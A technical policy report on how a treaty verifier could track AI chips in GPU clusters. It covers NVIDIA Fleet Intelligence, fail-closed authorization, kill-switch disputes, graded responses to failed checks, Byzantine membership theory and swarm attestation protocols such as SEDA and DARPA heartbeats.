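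A more basic problem for a treaty verifier is that withholding a key would not stop a developer from training its own model. The method works because the operator needs a secret that belongs to somebody else, but this developer already has the weights and the data, and can keep unencrypted copies.

The operator also has physical access to the machines. In *C8s*, Asad, McClurg and Andrade (2026) describe a commercial system that releases keys only to attested workloads. They assume that whoever houses the hardware will not attack it physically, and cite three recent demonstrations that such attacks work on current processors. A regulator could not make that assumption about an operator under investigation. They also don't promise availability, since an operator can always shut a machine down.

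### Fleet Intelligence and machines that stop reporting

NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. NVIDIA described it as an optional service that customers install themselves and that cannot change how a GPU operates. A program on each server, called the agent, sends data on power, temperature, use and errors to NVIDIA.

NVIDIA says the service attests GPUs daily or on demand and shows whether each one passed. It can attest Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs but not the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. For clusters like those in most of Meta's published logs, it would therefore supply error data without signed proof of which chips produced it.

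A daily check would miss a 10-minute absence 99.3% of the time and a 12-hour absence half the time, by the formula for epochs of fixed length. Between checks, the agent sends regular signals that it is running. NVIDIA describes GPU signatures only for the daily check, so these signals seem to depend on software on the operator's server. An operator could probably imitate the signals after removing the GPUs. A regulator would need the right to trigger the on-demand check at times the operator could not predict.

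When a machine stops reporting, NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* records the time of last contact. According to its release notes, a chart shows the share of machines online on each of the past 10 days. Customers can also have the service automatically remove machines after a period offline. This option is off by default, and the service keeps a list of the machines it removed, which still appear in inventory reports. A verifier would want that list because a chip secretly taken out of the data center would end up on it.

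Customers can mute alerts, and NVIDIA's *Settings* explains that a muting rule applies to the whole fleet and hides the muted alerts from the dashboard. Customers also choose how long the service keeps data, and the default of 365 days is too short for a custody record that follows a chip from installation to retirement. NVIDIA can sign a customer's inventory report, but the signature doesn't show that the customer enrolled every GPU it owns. A regulator using the service would need its own copy of the records and its own list of chips.

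Many missing reports would have innocent causes. NVIDIA's *Troubleshooting* tells customers with connection problems to check their firewall and network settings. The release notes also describe bugs in the software itself. In one early version, the agent could not send initial data about a machine if the driver failed to see even one of its GPUs, and a hung driver could also stop it from sending. Another version reported duplicate serial numbers for GB200 GPUs. A regulator that penalized every gap or mismatch would therefore have punished some customers for NVIDIA's bugs.

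On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use the service, which had been optional, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mostly rent out GPUs. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the tool will verify the identity and location of chips for audits by the US Commerce Department. It covers more than 100,000 GPUs and estimates location partly from network delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

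NVIDIA will also send inspectors to check sites in person, according to *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026). A machine that stops reporting may therefore now lead to a visit, but still not to an automatic stop. NVIDIA does not appear to have published a limit on how long a machine can go without reporting before someone investigates.

### Racks attested as one unit

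NVIDIA wants to attest a whole Vera Rubin rack as a single trusted system. Nertney and Gilson said in their June 2026 talk that preventing relay and substitution attacks requires binding the rack's parts together. They also reported that manufacturers implement attestation inconsistently and that standards for attestation policy have gaps.

If each rack received a single attestation result, one broken GPU would make the whole rack fail. Suppose each GPU has a 0.1% chance of being unable to attest at a given moment. The chance that at least one of the 72 GPUs in a rack fails is then 1 − 0.999⁷², or 7%. In a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, about 100 broken ones would cause some 97 racks to fail, with almost 7,000 GPUs in them. If failing meant losing a key, nearly all the GPUs affected would be healthy.

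Binding the parts together also conflicts with repair, because a technician who replaces a dead GPU makes the same physical change as an attacker who substitutes one. The verifier can tell them apart only if it has checked the old chip's custody record and approved a new list of parts beforehand. Otherwise, tighter binding would lead it to flag honest repairs as attacks.

### Whether a regulator's check should fail closed

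Under a fail-open rule, an operator can block the verifier at the firewall or crash the attestation software, and its GPUs will keep running unobserved. If the check fails closed, an operator that does this loses the use of its GPUs.

This matters most for chips that an operator falsely reports as broken. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggest modified firmware that would need occasional authorization from the manufacturer or a regulator for a chip to keep working. Suppose each authorization lasts 24 hours. An operator that declares two healthy eight-GPU nodes broken could then use them for at most 384 GPU-hours. Without the firmware, it could use them for 11,520 GPU-hours in a 30-day month. If the operator renews the authorization, the renewals prove that the chips aren't broken. The calculation assumes that nobody defeats the firmware.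 Petrie and Aarne say it is harder to circumvent than ordinary software but doesn't fully resist physical attacks.

When a service fails closed, the amount of work lost depends on how much stops. Checking 100,000 GPUs every hour means 2.4 million checks a day. If one check in a million fails by mistake, a false failure occurs about once every 10 hours. If each one stops a synchronous job for the 10 minutes that Salpekar and colleagues allow for recovery, the job loses 1.6% of its time. If a person must clear each failure before the job resumes, and that takes four hours, the job loses 29%.

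If only the GPU that failed the check stops, and the training software replaces its node, a false failure disrupts training about as much as a hardware failure. A cluster of this size already has between 29 and 80 hardware failures a day, so two or three more would add little disruption. The usual objection to failing closed, that one mistake can idle a whole cluster, therefore applies mainly when stops last until somebody intervenes or when rules cover more than the affected node.

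An outage at the verifier is harder to contain, because every chip fails its check at once. A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. If every cluster in a country depended on it and stopped as soon as it went down, an ordinary software fault would cause a national outage. Authorizations that outlast the outage mostly prevent this. If chips renew every hour and each authorization lasts 24 hours, the service can be down for 23 hours before any chip stops. However, an operator that cuts off the verifier completely can then run its whole cluster unobserved for up to a day, or 2.4 million GPU-hours on 100,000 GPUs. The cutoff would be conspicuous, and the operator could do it only once before the chips stopped.

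### The dispute over kill switches

A system that can stop chips is a target for attackers who want to stop them. In August 2025, NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* called built-in controls for disabling GPUs a gift to hackers and hostile actors. NVIDIA argued that these controls create a single point of failure in hardware that hospitals, air-traffic radar and banks rely on. It cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US government design for encryption with government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. NVIDIA accepts software that can lock or wipe a device if the user controls it, but objects to built-in controls that the user cannot remove.

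NVIDIA was answering pundits and policymakers who, it said, had proposed such controls. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require export-controlled chips to have a way of verifying their location, but it would not mandate kill switches, as Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) noted. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replied to NVIDIA in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill "explicitly forbids" such mechanisms. But the clause it quotes only rules out reading the bill as requiring them, so a manufacturer could still add one voluntarily.

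The bill would allow facility inspections, company attestations or location signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Under all of these methods, a chip that fails a check can keep running. In November 2026, the bill was one of three chip-security bills that the Senate was considering for its annual defense bill. One of its sponsors, Representative Bill Foster, plans a stricter bill that would require a license to operate an advanced GPU. Someone would have to verify the license before the chip could connect. NVIDIA's objection applies much more directly to that plan.

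The objection is serious, but it applies less to some designs than to others. If chips obey a signed stop command, anyone who steals the signing key can stop every chip at once. If chips instead need periodic authorization, a thief with the key can only keep running chips that should have stopped. To stop chips, an attacker would have to block renewals until the existing authorizations ran out. With 24-hour authorizations, the verifier would have most of a day to respond. The renewal service would still be a single point of failure, as NVIDIA warns, unless several independent services could each issue authorizations, which would give a thief more keys to steal.

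NVIDIA's acceptance tests include a limited remote stop, in which a model's owner can disable a key to prevent the model from starting. The customer has agreed to this, and the GPU can still run other work. A regulator's stop would apply without the customer's agreement and would prevent the GPU from running any work. Still, the tests show that refusing to start a workload is ordinary commercial practice when the parties have agreed on who may refuse.

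### Hardware that shows tampering and hardware that disables itself

Petrie and Aarne's proposal, known as flexHEG, would give each AI chip a "guarantee processor" that checks what the chip computes and a secure enclosure that protects both the chip and the processor from physical attack. Petrie and Aarne distinguish tamper-evident enclosures, which show an inspector that somebody has opened them, from tamper-responsive ones, which permanently disable the chip before an attacker can extract its keys or get around the checks.

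They argue that tamper evidence is enough to verify what a chip has done, because an operator could not tamper with many chips without somebody finding out. Tamper evidence deters an operator that wants to cheat in secret, but not one that has decided to break the agreement openly. To guarantee how that operator will use its chips in the future, the hardware must be able to disable itself.

In a cluster with constant repairs, the choice between tamper-evident and self-disabling enclosures determines what happens after a false alarm. Suppose 0.1% of the enclosures on 100,000 chips are triggered by mistake each year. If the enclosures are tamper-evident, the verifier has about 100 chips a year to inspect. If they are self-disabling, the operator permanently loses those chips, which can no longer prove their identity. Careless technicians could trigger more. Petrie and Aarne's design goals include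 rare false alarms and either regular maintenance or a configuration that tolerates partial hardware failure. An enclosure that allowed maintenance would need a way for authorized people to open it and a record of who did.

Neither kind would become common soon if manufacturers had to build it into the chip. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with this hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development. Parts added to existing chips, or new firmware, could arrive sooner but would be easier to defeat. For several years, a verifier would therefore have to rely mostly on people to respond.

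### Graded responses

A verifier can start with a mild response and move to a harsher one if the failure continues. No published scheme for GPU clusters appears to specify such a sequence, so the one below is an inference from the failure data and the services above. It assumes that one eight-GPU node in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has failed its check.

| Response | If the failure is innocent | If the operator is cheating |
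|---|---|---|
| Retry for 5 minutes | Nobody loses anything noticeable | The operator gains 0.7 GPU-hours |
| Grace period of 24 hours | Nobody loses anything noticeable | The operator gains 192 GPU-hours |
| Exclude the node | The operator loses a node and perhaps some training time | The operator keeps eight GPUs outside the job |
| Allow no new jobs | The operator's other users wait | The current job continues |
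| Inspect the site | The verifier pays for the visit, and the operator has to admit outsiders | The operator has until the visit to hide the evidence |
| Stop the cluster | The operator loses up to 2.4 million GPU-hours a day | The violation ends at this site |

Retries remove most accidental failures, such as a network link that drops out for a second. Each retry needs a fresh random number, and the verifier should record the failures even when a later attempt succeeds. A node that regularly answers only on the third attempt, several minutes late, may have a bad cable, or it may be doing other work that the operator has to interrupt first. Retries don't help during an outage, when every attempt fails for the same reason.

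During a grace period, the verifier and the other parties to the agreement bear the risk. One node's 192 GPU-hours are trivial, but an operator that used 80 such periods a day on healthy nodes would gain as much computing as 640 GPUs running continuously. The verifier therefore has to limit the total grace time as well as the length of each period. It should not count failures caused by its own outages toward that total. It can tell an outage from a blocked connection by checking whether other sites can still reach its servers.

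Excluding a node that fails a check shifts most of the harm from a mistake to the operator. Removing a node from an ordinary synchronous job forces a restart, and 10 minutes of recovery on 100,000 GPUs uses about 16,700 GPU-hours. The verifier could instead exclude the node at the job's next natural interruption, which is when ByteDance makes its less urgent code changes. If the job fails every 50 minutes on average, the node would stay in it for about another 50 minutes and do about 7 GPU-hours of unverified work. An excluded node can still compute, so the operator should power it down or seal it until it passes a check.

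A ban on new jobs must define "new". If a restart counts as a new job, the ban will stop a 100,000-GPU run at its next hardware failure, within about an hour. The verifier could let a job resume if the hash of the loaded checkpoint matches the one the job signed before the failure. The ban would then affect the operator's other projects and customers. This gives the operator a reason to cooperate, but it may punish people who have nothing to do with the failed check, so the ban suits an operator with many unexplained failures better than one with a single node that doesn't respond.

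An inspection is the first of these responses that can establish what happened to a chip that will never sign again. Inspections are slow and expensive, so on a cluster with dozens of failures a day, the verifier could investigate only a few of them in person. It could choose nodes that keep disappearing after repairs, chips with overdue vendor receipts, and a random sample of the rest. The random sample matters because an operator that knew the other criteria could keep its diverted chips from meeting them.

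If stopping the cluster is a mistake, the operator bears nearly all the loss, and a long stop could cost more than the suspected violation was worth. A few unresponsive chips are too weak a reason to stop it, since every large cluster has them. Better reasons would be a valid signature from a chip the operator had declared destroyed, replicas stored in place of the broken chips, or a refusal to admit inspectors.

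## What distributed-systems theory says about membership and lying members

For more than forty years, computer scientists have studied how a group of machines can keep an agreed list of its members when some of them crash or lie. Most of their theorems limit how many members may be faulty. In a training cluster, one operator controls all the hosts, cables and power supplies, so a limit on the number of faulty hosts offers little protection. The signing hardware inside the chips is harder for the operator to control, and some of the theorems apply to it. The papers don't discuss AI chips, so applying their results to attestation is an inference.

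### Slow machines and crashed machines

A system is *asynchronous* if nothing limits how long a message or a computation may take. In 1985, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* that no protocol for such a system can guarantee a common decision if even one machine may crash. This holds even when the network delivers every message correctly and exactly once, no machine sends false information, and the machines only have to agree on 0 or 1. Because the machines have no synchronized clocks and can't use time limits, there is no way to tell whether a machine that hasn't replied has crashed or is just slow.

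The proof calls a state undecided if the group could still end up with either answer. Some starting state must be undecided. If every starting state led to a fixed answer, then switching the machines' preferences from 0 to 1 one at a time would at some point flip the answer by changing a single machine's preference. But if that machine never sends a message, the others can't tell the two cases apart and must decide the same way in both. The rest of the proof shows that unlucky delays can keep the group undecided forever. The answer can't depend on one machine's next step, because the others must be able to finish without that machine in case it has crashed, and they would have no way to know which way its step had gone.

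In the same paper, Fischer and colleagues also show that agreement is possible if more than half the machines work at the start and none dies while the protocol runs. An honest cluster would nearly always meet these conditions during a short roll call. With one failure every 50 minutes on average, the chance of a failure during a 10-second roll call is about 0.3%. They also stress that their impossibility theorem doesn't rule out practical solutions, which need realistic assumptions about timing.

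A single verifier avoids much of the difficulty because it doesn't need the chips to agree on anything. It can set a deadline and determine whether a chip missed it, but it can't tell from that alone why the reply was late.

In *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), Chandra and Toueg asked what information about crashes would make agreement possible. They gave each machine a *failure detector*, a component that lists the machines it suspects of having crashed and that may be wrong. Completeness means that crashed machines are eventually suspected, and accuracy limits false suspicions. Weak forms of both are enough if more than half the machines work. Eventually, each crashed machine must be permanently suspected by some working machine, and at least one working machine must no longer be suspected by any other. The detectors may keep wrongly suspecting other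 working machines. Without a working majority, two halves of the group could each suspect the other and reach opposite decisions.

Most real failure detectors use time limits. In Chandra and Toueg's example, each machine regularly announces that it is alive, and any machine that doesn't hear from it in time adds it to a list of suspects. If the announcement arrives late, the listener removes the suspicion and allows more time in future. This works well among honest machines, but an operator could exploit it. If a verifier started with a limit of 30 seconds and doubled it after every late reply, ten deliberately late replies would stretch the limit to eight and a half hours, so the verifier should cap it.

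The harm done by a false suspicion depends on how the system responds to it. An older system called Isis removed every suspected machine from the group, so each mistake removed a working one. It therefore needed a cautious time limit of more than 10 seconds. In Chandra and Toueg's approach, the suspected machine stays in the group, so a mistake can delay a decision but can't produce two conflicting ones.

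Schiper concludes in *Failure Detection vs Group Membership in Fault-Tolerant Distributed Systems* that suspecting a machine and excluding it should be separate steps. A healthy machine that the group excludes by mistake has to rejoin and copy the current state from the others, which takes a lot of resources. He would exclude a machine only when another one has run out of room to store messages for it. A verifier could likewise mark a silent chip as suspected within seconds and remove it from the list only when the operator declares it broken or the absence allowance runs out.

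### Agreeing on the list

Distributed-systems researchers call each numbered version of the membership list a *view*, which corresponds to the signed list for one membership epoch. In *From Set Membership to Group Membership*, Schiper and Toueg point out that keeping such a list involves two separate problems: finding out which machines are up, and agreeing on each new version. Neither can be solved with certainty in an asynchronous system where machines may crash.

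They prove the second impossibility with only two machines, A and B, which start with the list {A, B}. If B is dead and A asks to remove it, A must eventually adopt the list {A}. Likewise, if A is dead and B asks to remove it, B must eventually adopt {B}. Suppose that both are alive but the network delays all messages between them. Each receives nothing from the other, just as if the other were dead, so A adopts {A} and B adopts {B}, and two different lists have the number 1. PyTorch's warning that elastic training software can form two quorums at once describes the same kind of failure.

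*On the impossibility of group membership* (1996) proves that a group of machines can't solve the membership problem in an asynchronous system with crashes, even if it may remove healthy machines it suspects, or kill them so that the suspicion becomes true. A fail-closed rule that powers off every silent chip would therefore not guarantee a consistent membership list.

Researchers have found several ways around the result, each of which changes an assumption. *Reaching Agreement on Processor Group Membership in Synchronous Distributed Systems* (Cristian) assumes that the network has known time limits and never splits, so all working machines can keep the same list and detect each failure within a fixed time. *A Possible Solution to the Impossible Membership Problem* (Franceschetti and Bruck, 1999) keeps the asynchronous network but requires only a consistent history of views.

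The approach closest to attestation has one reliable server outside the group keep the membership list. In Schiper and Toueg's design, the server receives requests to add or remove members and handles them one at a time. For each change, it raises the view number by one and sends out the new list. Two different lists can't have the same number because only the server assigns numbers. An outside verifier is already in this position, so it can number the epochs without a vote among the chips.

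An optional rule in the same design would be useful to a verifier. Each request names the view in which a member issued it, and the server ignores the request if the list has since changed. Without this rule, an operator could obtain a valid removal request for a node in epoch 8, hold it until the node had returned to service, and deliver it in epoch 20 to remove the node from the list.

### How many liars a group can tolerate

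The results so far assume that faulty machines stop. In a *Byzantine fault*, a machine may do anything, including lie. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, by Pease, Shostak and Lamport, showed that three computers are not enough to tolerate one faulty one, although engineers had generally assumed they were.

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) explains the reason with a story about a commander and two lieutenants, any one of the three of whom may be a traitor. The commander orders Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 says he was told to retreat. Lieutenant 1 can't tell whether Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders. He has to attack, because the commander may be loyal. By the same reasoning, if Lieutenant 2 was told to retreat, he has to retreat. A traitorous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack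 and the other retreat.

With a fourth general, each lieutenant can compare three versions of the order and follow the majority. Tolerating f traitors requires at least 3f + 1 generals. If nine generals could tolerate three traitors, then three generals could tolerate one by each simulating three of the nine, which the story shows is impossible.

If the commander signs his orders, the lieutenants can show each other what they received, and two contradictory signed orders expose him. Lamport and colleagues prove that signed messages allow agreement with any number of traitors. But they assume that every message between loyal generals arrives and that a general can detect when a message is missing. A general can't detect missing messages in an asynchronous network, so signatures alone no longer reduce the number of generals needed to tolerate a given number of traitors.

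*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) describes a protocol that keeps copies of a service consistent as long as fewer than a third of them are faulty. The protocol is fast enough for ordinary use on networks like the internet. Any decision needs the support of a minimum number of members, called a quorum.

The protection comes from the overlap between quorums. Let A and B be two quorums of q members each, in a group of n. Together they contain at most n different members, so

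|A ∩ B| = |A| + |B| − |A ∪ B| ≥ 2q − n

In a group of 10 with a quorum of 7, any two quorums share at least 2 × 7 − 10 = 4 members. If at most three members lie, at least one of those four is honest. An honest member signs only one list per epoch, so two conflicting lists for the same epoch can't both collect seven signatures.

A quorum of eight would overlap even more, but three silent members could then block every decision. The quorum can be at most n − f, so that the group can proceed without its faulty members, and the overlap has to be at least f + 1, so that it includes an honest one. Combining the two conditions gives

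2(n − f) − n ≥ f + 1, and therefore n ≥ 3f + 1

With nine members, three of them liars, a quorum could have at most six members. Two quorums might then share only three members, and all three could be liars.

The calculation is harder to rely on when members come and go. *A secure group membership protocol* (Reiter, 1996) describes a protocol in which honest members control every change to the list, as long as the number of corrupted members in each view stays below a limit. Ordinary breakdowns can push a group over such a limit. Under the 3f + 1 rule, ten members can tolerate three liars, but if one honest member breaks and leaves, the remaining nine can tolerate only two.

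### Trusted counters

Much of the overhead of tolerating lying machines comes from the possibility that one will send conflicting messages to different recipients. Veronese, Correia and colleagues, in *Efficient Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2013), prevent this with a small tamperproof component in each machine that contains little more than a counter and a key. For each message the machine sends, the component raises the counter by one and certifies that the new number belongs to that message. It never repeats or skips a number, even if an attacker controls the rest of the machine.

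When a corrupted machine can withhold messages but can't send two different messages with the same number, two quorums need to share only one member, and that member doesn't have to be honest. This lowers the number of members needed to tolerate f faulty ones to 2f + 1, the same as for crashes alone.

| Possible faults | Smallest overlap needed | Members needed for f faults | For three faults |
|---|---|---|---|
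| Crashes only | 1 | 2f + 1 | 7 members, quorum of 4 |
| Lies | f + 1 | 3f + 1 | 10 members, quorum of 7 |
| Lies, with a trusted counter in every member | 1 | 2f + 1 | 7 members, quorum of 4 |

Veronese and colleagues offer two ways to certify the numbers. One uses secret keys shared among the tamperproof components, so only those components can check a certificate. The other uses digital signatures, which anyone can check with a public key. Signatures suit attestation better, because the verifier is outside the cluster and opening one chip wouldn't reveal the others' keys.

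Current GPU attestation doesn't show what else a chip has signed, so this kind of counter would be a new feature. It would have to keep its value through a reset, like the operation counter suggested for tracking work across restarts.

### One operator behind every host

By the 3f + 1 rule, a cluster of 12,500 nodes could tolerate up to 4,166 lying nodes. But the nodes are not independent, because an operator that can change the software on one host can change it on all of them. All 12,500 nodes could therefore lie.

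Veronese and colleagues say their limits depend on the machines being independent. The machines should run different operating systems and application software, because otherwise an attacker who can break into one can break into all of them with little extra effort. Training clusters are built from nearly identical nodes administered by one team, which would have the passwords to all of them even if every node ran different software.

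Votes by host software therefore prove very little. If ordinary host software on 99 of a cluster's 100 nodes declares that node 37 is dead, the operator could have written all 99 declarations.

Moving the votes into tamperproof hardware doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the signing hardware in each GPU of a 100-node cluster tests its neighbors and reports the results accurately. If the operator unplugs node 37 from the cluster network and uses it for something else, the other 99 nodes will correctly report that it doesn't answer. Lamport and colleagues considered generals who can communicate only through certain others, and found that nothing is guaranteed if all the messages between two loyal generals pass through traitors. The operator is in the same position as those traitors, because every message in the cluster passes through the operator's cables.

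The signing hardware limits which lies the operator can tell. The operator can't make a chip sign a false report without breaking into it, but it can cut the chip's power or block its reply. The likely fault is therefore an *omission*, in which a true message fails to arrive. A journal article on Castro and Liskov's protocol, *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, notes that delaying honest machines is generally easier than taking control of them. Delaying them is trivial for an operator that owns the network.

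Omission can make a working chip look dead, but not the reverse, so the number of valid replies is a reliable minimum for the number of working chips but doesn't give a maximum.

The signing hardware isn't perfectly independent either. Most of the chips in a cluster come from one manufacturer and run the same firmware, so a single flaw could expose them all. But if an attacker has to open chips physically, one at a time, counting how many the attacker could corrupt makes sense again.

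### Guarantees that survive

A verifier can still prevent the operator from keeping two versions of the membership history. Suppose a cluster has 800 GPUs, each with a trusted counter, and a new list is valid only if 784 of the old members sign it. Two conflicting lists for the same epoch would share at least 2 × 784 − 800 = 768 signers. Each of those GPUs would have used two counter values, for example 41 for one list and 42 for the other. A verifier that accepts each chip's values only in order would require statement 41 before accepting the list signed with 42. To hide the other list, the operator would have to break into at least 768 chips.

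This requirement is much stronger than PyTorch's advice that the old and new groups should share at least one member. One shared member is enough to prevent accidental splits among honest replicas, but an operator could deceive the verifier by corrupting just that member. The signatures show that the history is consistent, but the 16 GPUs that didn't sign could still be working.

Counters also expose selective omission. If the operator blocks statement 42 and lets 43 through, the verifier sees the gap. If it blocks everything from 42 onward, the chip looks dead until the blocking stops, and its next report shows how many statements it signed in the meantime. If a chip supposedly spent a week switched off in a sealed box but its counter rose by 500, it was either not in the box or not switched off. An unchanged counter is weaker evidence that the chip was idle, because a chip can compute without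 signing anything. Detecting that would require a counter of the chip's operations.

The verifier has to set the time limits, since the operator controls the clocks on its hosts. Cristian's work assumes a limit on network message delay, and the protocol may fail if that assumption is wrong. An agreement could instead require the operator to return each reply within, say, 60 seconds, and count a late reply against it whatever the cause. The verifier could then record an absence without finding out whether a chip was slow, cut off or dead. The rule would need an exception for faults on the verifier's side and in public networks that neither party controls.

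The verifier must also decide how to interpret a missing reply. Because a treacherous commander may send no order at all, Lamport and colleagues had the lieutenants treat silence as "retreat". Their proof works with any default, as long as all the loyal lieutenants use the same one. A verifier that treats silence as "broken" lets the operator gain from every blocked reply. Treating silence as "possibly working" counts blocked replies toward the operator's unexplained computing, which is safer for the verifier but also counts real breakdowns against honest operators until a custody record explains them.

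No protocol can force the operator to keep the process going. *Live SMR in Partitionable Networks* (2022) shows that no protocol can guarantee consensus if one working machine's incoming or outgoing links may drop messages, even if all the other working machines eventually have fast, reliable links. An operator could cause this by misconfiguring a single switch port. The verifier should therefore not wait for the chips to agree among themselves before it acts. If too few old members sign a new list, it can keep the last valid one in force and treat the unsigned change as unexplained.

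A design that combines signed lists, counters and deadlines would need a formal proof. Lamport and colleagues warn that they know of no area of computer science or mathematics where informal reasoning is more likely to lead to errors than this one.

### Several verifiers who distrust each other

The theorems about Byzantine protocols could still be useful for the verifiers. An agreement between states might have several verifiers, and none of them would want to rely on a server run by a rival. Schiper and Toueg suggest replacing their single reliable server with a group of servers that behaves like one. The group needs 2f + 1 servers to tolerate f crashes, and it tolerates only crashes, not servers that lie. Verifiers who might lie would need a Byzantine protocol, with at least four members to tolerate one liar, seven for two and ten for three.

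The independence assumption is much more plausible here. Each state would run its own machines, with its own staff and perhaps its own software, and rival states have reasons not to cheat together. The assumption could still fail if several verifiers belonged to one alliance. Ten verifiers can tolerate three liars, but not a bloc of four that votes together. An operator's own government should probably count as a potential liar.

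Trusted counters could reduce the number of verifiers needed to tolerate one liar from four to three, but they are poorly suited to this use because every state would have unlimited access to its own counter. Veronese and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is at a disadvantage when an attacker has physical access to a machine, because even special hardware is hard to protect from its owner. Keeping the fourth verifier seems better than relying on trusted counters.

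A group of ten verifiers with a quorum of seven could also protect an honest operator. A hostile verifier might claim that it never received a chip's report. If seven verifiers have signed a receipt for the report, and at most three of the ten are lying, any group of seven will include at least one honest verifier that signed the receipt, so the accusation would fail.

The extra work would be modest, because the verifiers could vote on a hash of each epoch's record instead of on every report. A cluster with 80 failures a day would need about 160 votes a day, or one every nine minutes on average. Veronese and colleagues count five communication steps in Castro and Liskov's protocol, so a vote would take about one second if each step between continents took 0.2 seconds. Long delays could postpone a vote but couldn't produce two valid records, because the protocol doesn't rely on timing to stay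 consistent.

Such a protocol settles disputes about what the verifiers received, but not about why a chip is silent.

An agreement between two rival states has only two natural verifiers, too few to tolerate even one liar. The states could invite two neutral states to join, or they could do without a common record, each keeping its own list and exchanging signed reports when the lists differ. Without a common record, either state could still prove to the other that a chip had answered, since anyone can check the signature, but neither could prove that a chip had not.

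## Attestation protocols for networks of small devices

Researchers developed collective attestation for sensors, factory controllers and robots. These devices are cheap and slow, and many communicate only with nearby devices over low-power radio. Checking thousands of them for malware one at a time over such links would take their owner too long, so since 2015 researchers have published dozens of protocols in which the devices share the work. Most of these protocols assume that the owner is honest and the attacker is an outsider, but in a GPU cluster the owner may be the attacker.

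### Counting the devices that pass

In *SEDA*, Asokan, Brasser and colleagues (2015) presented what they believe was the first attestation protocol for networks of small devices. The verifier sends a random challenge to any one device, and the request spreads from neighbor to neighbor. Each device treats the one that first sent it the request as its parent, so the network forms a tree. Each parent checks its children's software and reports to its own parent how many devices below it took part and how many passed. The device at the top signs the final totals.

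In a network of s devices, the verifier accepts the result only if

β = τ = s − 1

where β is the number of devices that passed and τ the number that took part. Both leave out the top device, which the verifier checks directly. With 800 devices, both totals must be 799. If 16 devices are silent and the others can still reach each other, both totals are 783 and the attestation fails. The verifier learns how many devices are missing but not which ones. An optional extension adds the identifiers of devices that failed.

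Asokan and colleagues deliberately treat a silent device as compromised, because whether it has failed or been compromised, it isn't working correctly. This makes sense for an owner who will repair the device whatever the cause, but a treaty verifier needs to know whether a silent chip is broken or has been diverted.

They also suggest checking only a random sample. In a swarm of about 100,000 devices, attesting 9% would be enough to estimate the share of healthy devices to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. In a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, one percentage point is 1,000 GPUs, so such a sample could miss a sizable diversion.

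The evaluation simulated up to 1,000,000 devices, using computing times for two security designs that no manufacturer had yet built into a chip. In tree-shaped networks, the running time grew logarithmically with the number of devices. The main weakness is physical attack, because anyone who extracts the keys from one device can forge the results for every device below it in the tree.

### DARPA's heartbeats

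To extract a device's keys, an attacker usually has to switch it off or take it away. *DARPA* (Ibrahim, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2016) uses this to detect physical attacks. (The name stands for "Device Attestation Resilient to Physical Attacks" and is unrelated to the US defense agency.) The devices regularly announce their presence to each other with a message called a *heartbeat*, and a missing heartbeat may mean that an attacker has captured the sender.

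The protocol depends on several assumptions. Capturing a device takes an attacker at least a known amount of time, and at least one device escapes capture. The devices have reliable clocks that agree to within a known error. Every device has its own signing key and knows the public keys of all the others. The network stays connected, and its layout doesn't change during a round of heartbeats. Ibrahim and colleagues exclude attacks that read keys from a running device, for example by measuring its power use. They also exclude attacks that only block devices, because they expect the attacker to want to stay unnoticed.

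A round works as follows:

1. When its timer runs out, each device signs a message containing the round number, the time and its own identifier, and sends it to its neighbors.

2. A device that receives a heartbeat checks the signature and the time. If both are valid, it adds the heartbeat to its log for that round and forwards it to its own neighbors.

3. The device stops listening once it has heard from everyone or the acceptance window closes. Any device missing from its log counts as absent.

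4. At the next attestation, the verifier sends a fresh challenge and each device returns its signed logs for all the rounds since the last one.

Capturing a device takes it offline long enough that at least one honest device's log will lack a heartbeat from it. The attacker can't add the heartbeat later, because the acceptance window has closed by the time the attacker has the keys. So if all the logs match and contain every heartbeat, no device was absent long enough to be captured.

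The interval between rounds has to satisfy a timing rule. Let δ be the largest difference between two clocks and t_tx the longest time a message needs to cross the network. The acceptance window is t_acc = δ + t_tx. If capturing a device takes at least T_cap, the heartbeat interval t_hb must satisfy

2 · t_acc < t_hb < T_cap − t_acc − δ

The lower limit presumably keeps one round from running into the next. The upper limit follows from the longest absence that could go unnoticed. A device could send one heartbeat as early as the clock error allows, disappear, and send the next just in time for the others to accept it. It would then be away for up to

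t_hb + t_tx + 2δ = t_hb + t_acc + δ

This must be shorter than T_cap, which gives the upper limit.

Suppose the clocks agree to within 1 second and a message takes at most 14 seconds, so the acceptance window is 15 seconds. If capturing a device takes at least an hour, the interval between heartbeats must be between 30 and 3,584 seconds. With a heartbeat every 10 minutes, the longest unnoticed absence is 616 seconds, far less than the time needed for capture. But if an attacker could capture a device in 45 seconds, the protocol couldn't work, because the interval would have to be longer than 30 seconds and shorter than 29.

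Each device also needs a clock that software can't change. Ibrahim and colleagues found that malware could turn back the clocks of the other devices, making those devices accept a captured device's heartbeat long after the deadline. A GPU would likewise need a clock that the operator's software can't change.

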